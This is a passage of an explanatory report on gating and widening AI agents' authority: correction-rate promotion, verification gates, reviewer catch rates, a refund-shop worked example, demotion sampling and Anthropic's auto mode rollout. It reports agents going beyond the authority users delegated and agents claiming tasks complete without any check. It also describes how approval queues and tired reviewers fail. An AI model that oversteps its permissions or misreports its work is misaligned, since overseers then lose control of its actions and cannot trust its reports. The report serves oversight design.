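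Permission should also be specific to a kind of action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble, which is no evidence that it can safely replace passwords that other systems depend on. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends recording these decisions in a table with one row per workflow, including the agent's level of autonomy, the person who answers for it and the date when the permission expires. With an expiry date, somebody has to renew the permission, so it is less likely to outlast the reasons for it.

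### Promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a scheme in which an agent earns authority separately for each skill. It starts by observing people at work. It then writes drafts in isolation, proposes outputs for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The main measure is the correction rate:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

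A window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs. Promotion decisions use windows that don't overlap, so each output counts only once. After the agent's first drafts, each further promotion has up to four conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It is also at or below a fixed limit.
- If the company has a validated automatic scorer, a large enough share of the outputs passes it.
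- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

Suppose the refund shop uses windows of 500 small refunds and a correction limit of 3%. Reviewers correct 40 refunds in the first window, then 31, 24 and 15. The correction rate falls from 8% in the first window to 3% in the fourth, so the agent qualifies if the other conditions hold.

The fixed limit is more sensible than the first condition, which requires improvement even when an agent has no room to improve. An agent with a steady correction rate of 1% would fail the first condition more often than not, because only chance would make one window better than another. An agent with no corrections three windows earlier could not pass.

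The agent automatically loses its level if the correction rate rises above a second limit or if its inputs become too unlike those it has handled before. It must then meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, also makes demotion easier than promotion. Promotion takes at least three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the level, while any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. *HAIF* also requires demotion when a team no longer has enough people to check the work, which the agent's own record would not show.

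Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can mean either a good agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally seeding errors to monitor whether reviewers are still engaged. However, their promotion formula doesn't include the results of this test, and they set no minimum catch rate. The demotion rule has a related problem, because once the agent acts alone, people look at fewer of its outputs and so correct fewer, even if its work gets worse. The shop would have to keep checking a random sample of outputs for the rule to work.

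In their pilot, one AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the researchers gave the first model an expert's methods and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to a different way of producing answers. This suggests the system can adapt to new topics, but the pilot didn't test promotion or demotion, since no agent gained or lost authority.

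### Promotion by independent checks

An agent's record can also come from checks that don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes this for coding agents. An agent's claim that it has finished counts as verified only if a check, such as a test or a run of the program, took place after the agent's last change to the code.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
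|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's help | A log of which edits succeeded, and a report of how much work nobody verified |
| L2 | Hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim verified or flagged, unverified work below a target, and no leaked passwords |
| L3 | Run several sessions and agents that build on each other's work | A record of the exact file version at every handover, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
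| L4 | Release code within set rules | A signed history for every file, results from independent tests, a log that others can replay, and automatic withdrawal of authority if results get worse |

Khan and Kumar K S measured some of these quantities in 45 real sessions from one developer. Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing code, only 136 (42%) had a check between the edit and the claim. The proposed target for L3 is 95%. Khan and Kumar K S also estimate that 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%).

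The rest of the work may still have been correct. The developer may have tested some of it by hand, which the log would not record. The prototype also detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed, so it currently counts a failed test as verification. Even an agent that reached 95% could be producing faulty code. Khan and Kumar K S list this flaw among the first things to fix.

Nobody has tested these gates in use either. The prototype only observes and can't grant or withdraw authority. Still, its approach has an advantage over the correction rate, because a tired reviewer can't make the agent's record look better. The approach is harder to apply to refunds, because a program can check whether an order already has a refund, but no automatic test can show whether a customer's story is true.

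### Why the reviewer's accuracy comes first

Where the record does depend on people, the shop has to correct it for what they miss:

estimated bad proposals = correct rejections ÷ catch rate

The shop's reviewer correctly rejected 14 of the week's 1,000 refunds. What this implies about the agent depends on the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Correct rejections | Estimated bad refunds | Bad refunds approved |
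|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial | 14 | 103 | 89 |

The two agents have the same visible record, but one makes a bad proposal about once in 50 refunds and the other about once in 10. A promotion rule based only on corrections would treat them alike.

An agent can also appear to improve because its reviewer has become less attentive. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 35% while the agent stayed the same, correct rejections would drop from 14 a week to 7. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, that drop would help the agent meet both conditions on its correction rate and so win promotion.

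Approval rates are also weak evidence that an agent is ready for wider authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a practitioner's suggestion that agents could earn wider authority once people approve about 95% of their proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports this figure. The shop's agent, at 93.7%, would fail this test, but it would pass if its reviewer approved everything without reading it. The rate should count only proposals approved unchanged, because a reviewer who always corrects the amount before approving would give a perfect approval rate to an agent that would pay the wrong amount on its own.

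The correction formula is accurate only if seeded errors and the agent's own errors are equally hard to spot. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of seeded errors because they look slightly artificial, but only 50% of real ones. Dividing the 14 correct rejections by 90% would give an estimate of about 16 bad refunds, when there were really 28.

A random audit of approved refunds is a good safeguard against this. On average, 100 approved refunds would include fewer than one bad refund in the first row of the table and about nine in the second. An auditor could tell the two apart in a day's work, without relying on seeded errors.

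### A gate for small refunds

Suppose 600 of the shop's 1,000 weekly proposals are for $50 or less, and these 600 include only two or three of the 20 bad refunds. The shop sets up a gate for these small refunds alone. For 20 weeks, the reviewer still decides on every small refund, and the shop adds five seeded errors a week, all of them small refunds.

| Condition | Threshold chosen by the shop | Result after 20 weeks |
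|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's catch rate | Lower bound of at least 60% | 70 of 100 seeded errors caught, lower bound 62% |
| Bad refunds among the agent's proposals | Upper bound of at most 1% | 35 correct rejections in 12,000, upper bound 0.63% |
| Running cost | No unexplained points outside the control limits | Met |
| Reversibility | The shop can cancel any refund for 24 hours, and the agent can pay at most $3,000 a day | Met, after changes to the payment software |

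To calculate the second row, the shop starts with the 35 rejections, excluding seeded errors, that the auditor confirmed were right. Dividing 35 by the catch rate of 0.7 gives a best estimate of 50 bad refunds in 12,000, or 0.42%. To allow for chance, the shop divides the upper 95% bound on the 35 rejections, about 46, by the lower bound on the catch rate, which gives 75 bad refunds, or 0.63%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the combined result holds with at least 90%.

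If the reviewer's catch rate were 13.6%, the same 35 rejections would imply about 257 bad refunds, or 2.1%, and both the agent and the reviewer would fail.

The thresholds are choices, not research findings, but the shop can work out their consequences. A 1% limit allows six bad refunds a week, with a direct loss of at most $300. A shop with smaller profits might choose 0.5%, and this agent would then need a longer test or a better reviewer to pass.

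The $50 limit should apply to the total refunded on an order, and the payment software should enforce it. If the limit applied to each payment, the agent could refund the $84 kettle in two payments of $42 without asking anyone. The $3,000 daily limit is there in case the agent malfunctions and pays hundreds of refunds before anyone notices. At an average of $25 each, 600 refunds a week come to about $2,100 a day, so this limit would rarely interfere with ordinary work.

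Passing the gate doesn't prove that promotion is worthwhile. Reviewing the small refunds costs $900 a week, and reworking the good ones that the reviewer wrongly rejects costs about $240. If the shop replaces review with a $225 weekly audit, it saves about $915 a week but pays about seven bad refunds every four weeks that the reviewer would have stopped. Promotion therefore saves money overall unless those refunds cost more than about $520 each on average.

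At $50 each, they are far below that. But if half of them went to fraudsters and eventually cost $1,000 each, the average loss would be about $525 and the saving would disappear. Before giving the agent wider authority, the shop should therefore check how many of the 35 bad refunds it caught were fraud.

### Sampling and demotion after promotion

Once the agent pays small refunds without review, an auditor checks 60 of them a week, chosen at random, against the full records. The shop returns the agent to full review if the auditor finds three or more bad refunds among the 240 checked in any four-week period.

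| True share of bad refunds | Chance of demotion in a four-week period |
|---|---|
| 0.42% (no change) | 8% |
| 2% | 86% |
| 3% | 97% |

The 8% false-alarm rate comes from responding quickly. An agent that hasn't changed would lose its authority by chance about once a year. The shop could make this rarer by requiring four bad refunds instead, but it would then miss a real decline more often.

A demotion rule also needs software to enforce it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, by Stephanie Jarmak, describes an approval queue she built to stop an agent from taking decisions reserved for people. An audit found that some scripts carried on without approval when a component was missing, so the system could report that approval existed while an action bypassed the person. The shop should test its rule by deliberately demoting the agent and checking that the next small refund waits for a reviewer.

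When the refund shop's agent is demoted, payments still inside their 24-hour hold should also go to the reviewer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a trading agent's authority shrinks while its order is waiting in a queue. The software rejects the order at the last step because it was approved before the agent's authority changed. Shajari has tested the design only with simulated trades.

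### Retesting after a model change

All this evidence comes from one version of the agent. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change is minor. Shajari also rejects the assumption that an agent keeps its authority after such a change.

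If every new model meant another 20 weeks of testing, the refund shop's agent might be under review most of the time. Most of those weeks went to measuring the reviewer with seeded errors, and the reviewer hasn't changed. The shop could therefore keep the old catch rate for the time being and test the new model for four weeks on 2,400 small refunds. With the same thresholds, the new model would pass if the reviewer correctly rejected no more than eight. A model exactly as good as the old one would fail about a quarter of the time and need a longer test.

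This shortcut depends on the new model making the same kinds of mistake as the old one. If its mistakes are more convincing, reviewers will catch fewer of them than the old catch rate implies, and the estimate of bad refunds will be too low. The shop should audit a random sample of approved refunds during those four weeks and write new seeded errors based on the mistakes it finds.

### How Anthropic widened Claude Code's authority

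Anthropic introduced auto mode, its automatic reviewer, in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* first announced it as a research preview for Team plan customers. The company warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when a user's intentions were unclear, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to examine the change.

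In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. In August, it had hoped to extend the default to Enterprise customers within about a month, but in October it was still promising to email their administrators before making the change.

Some of this resembles the refund shop's gate. Anthropic tested people and the automatic reviewer on the same dangerous commands, hired outside companies to attack the system, and kept a fallback to manual approval after repeated blocks. It also set a permanent limit. Auto mode is never supposed to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

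Anthropic changed the default for many kinds of action at once, although some may be much safer than others. The announcement gives no upper limit on the share of bad actions in ordinary sessions, and no result that would make the company withdraw the default. A session returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but other sessions are unaffected. This rule might not be triggered if auto mode slowly got worse for everyone.

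### Users who widen authority themselves

Many users had given agents wider authority without waiting for any gate. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and the share of users with their own rules for skipping prompts was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode, the new default, narrows the agent's authority for some of these users because it ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any program. Those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

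People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

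Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but users interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical details or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced group may also be unusual, since people who had bad experiences with the agent were probably less likely to reach 750 sessions.

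These users are in effect deciding informally whether to give the agent wider authority, based on a long series of sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong. If they notice as few bad commands as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, those sessions are weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### The case for faster expansion

Even so, there are good reasons to move faster than the refund shop does. A slow approval process is risky if people respond by switching the checks off. According to Anthropic, engineers at Gusto were starting to do this before the company adopted auto mode. An automatic reviewer that misses some bad actions is still safer than no reviewer, so it should be compared with what people actually do, which may be very different from carefully approving every step.

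Delay also reduces how much useful work gets done. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, although early adopters may already have been more productive. The company also believes that agents could handle more independence than they get. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

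Anthropic compares the longest stretches of work in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, with an outside estimate that one of its models could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that the two figures measure different things. For decisions about authority, it matters more that the five-hour estimate is for a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time may be very useful to someone who checks its work, but that success rate doesn't justify removing the checks.

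The best argument for granting authority quickly is that most actions are easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and keeping stricter rules for areas such as healthcare. The refund shop could let the agent look up orders and draft replies immediately, and apply the 20-week test only to payments.

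### The case for caution

Agents can do more than people wanted, even when nobody is attacking them. Of the 695 incidents examined in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), 261 (38%) involved an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) built a test from 44 real cases of this kind, none of which involved a malicious user or agent. These figures don't measure how often agents overstep, because both collections consist of cases where something went wrong.

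User complaints also don't support the idea that agents' main problem is asking too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 4.2% of reports described an agent that took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, while 1.2% described one that asked needlessly. People are more likely to complain about a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so the true ratio could be quite different.

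Many organisations also lack the records that any promotion decision needs. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off but cannot audit every action. Such an organisation could not run the refund shop's gate, and might not discover that it should demote an agent.

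A low catch rate makes an agent's past record unreliable, because reviewers missed most of its bad actions. It also means that removing human review would lose little protection, which is sometimes used as an argument for removing it. The more sensible response is to find a better check before widening the agent's authority.

A local record may never be long enough to test for rare and severe failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one small refund in 100,000 leads to a disaster, the shop would need about 300,000 refunds without a disaster. At 600 a week, that would take nearly ten years, and the shop would have replaced the model many times by then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that some actions should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record. Jarmak's list for software includes deleting whole folders and overwriting a project's shared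 history. The shop might put any change to a customer's bank details on its list.
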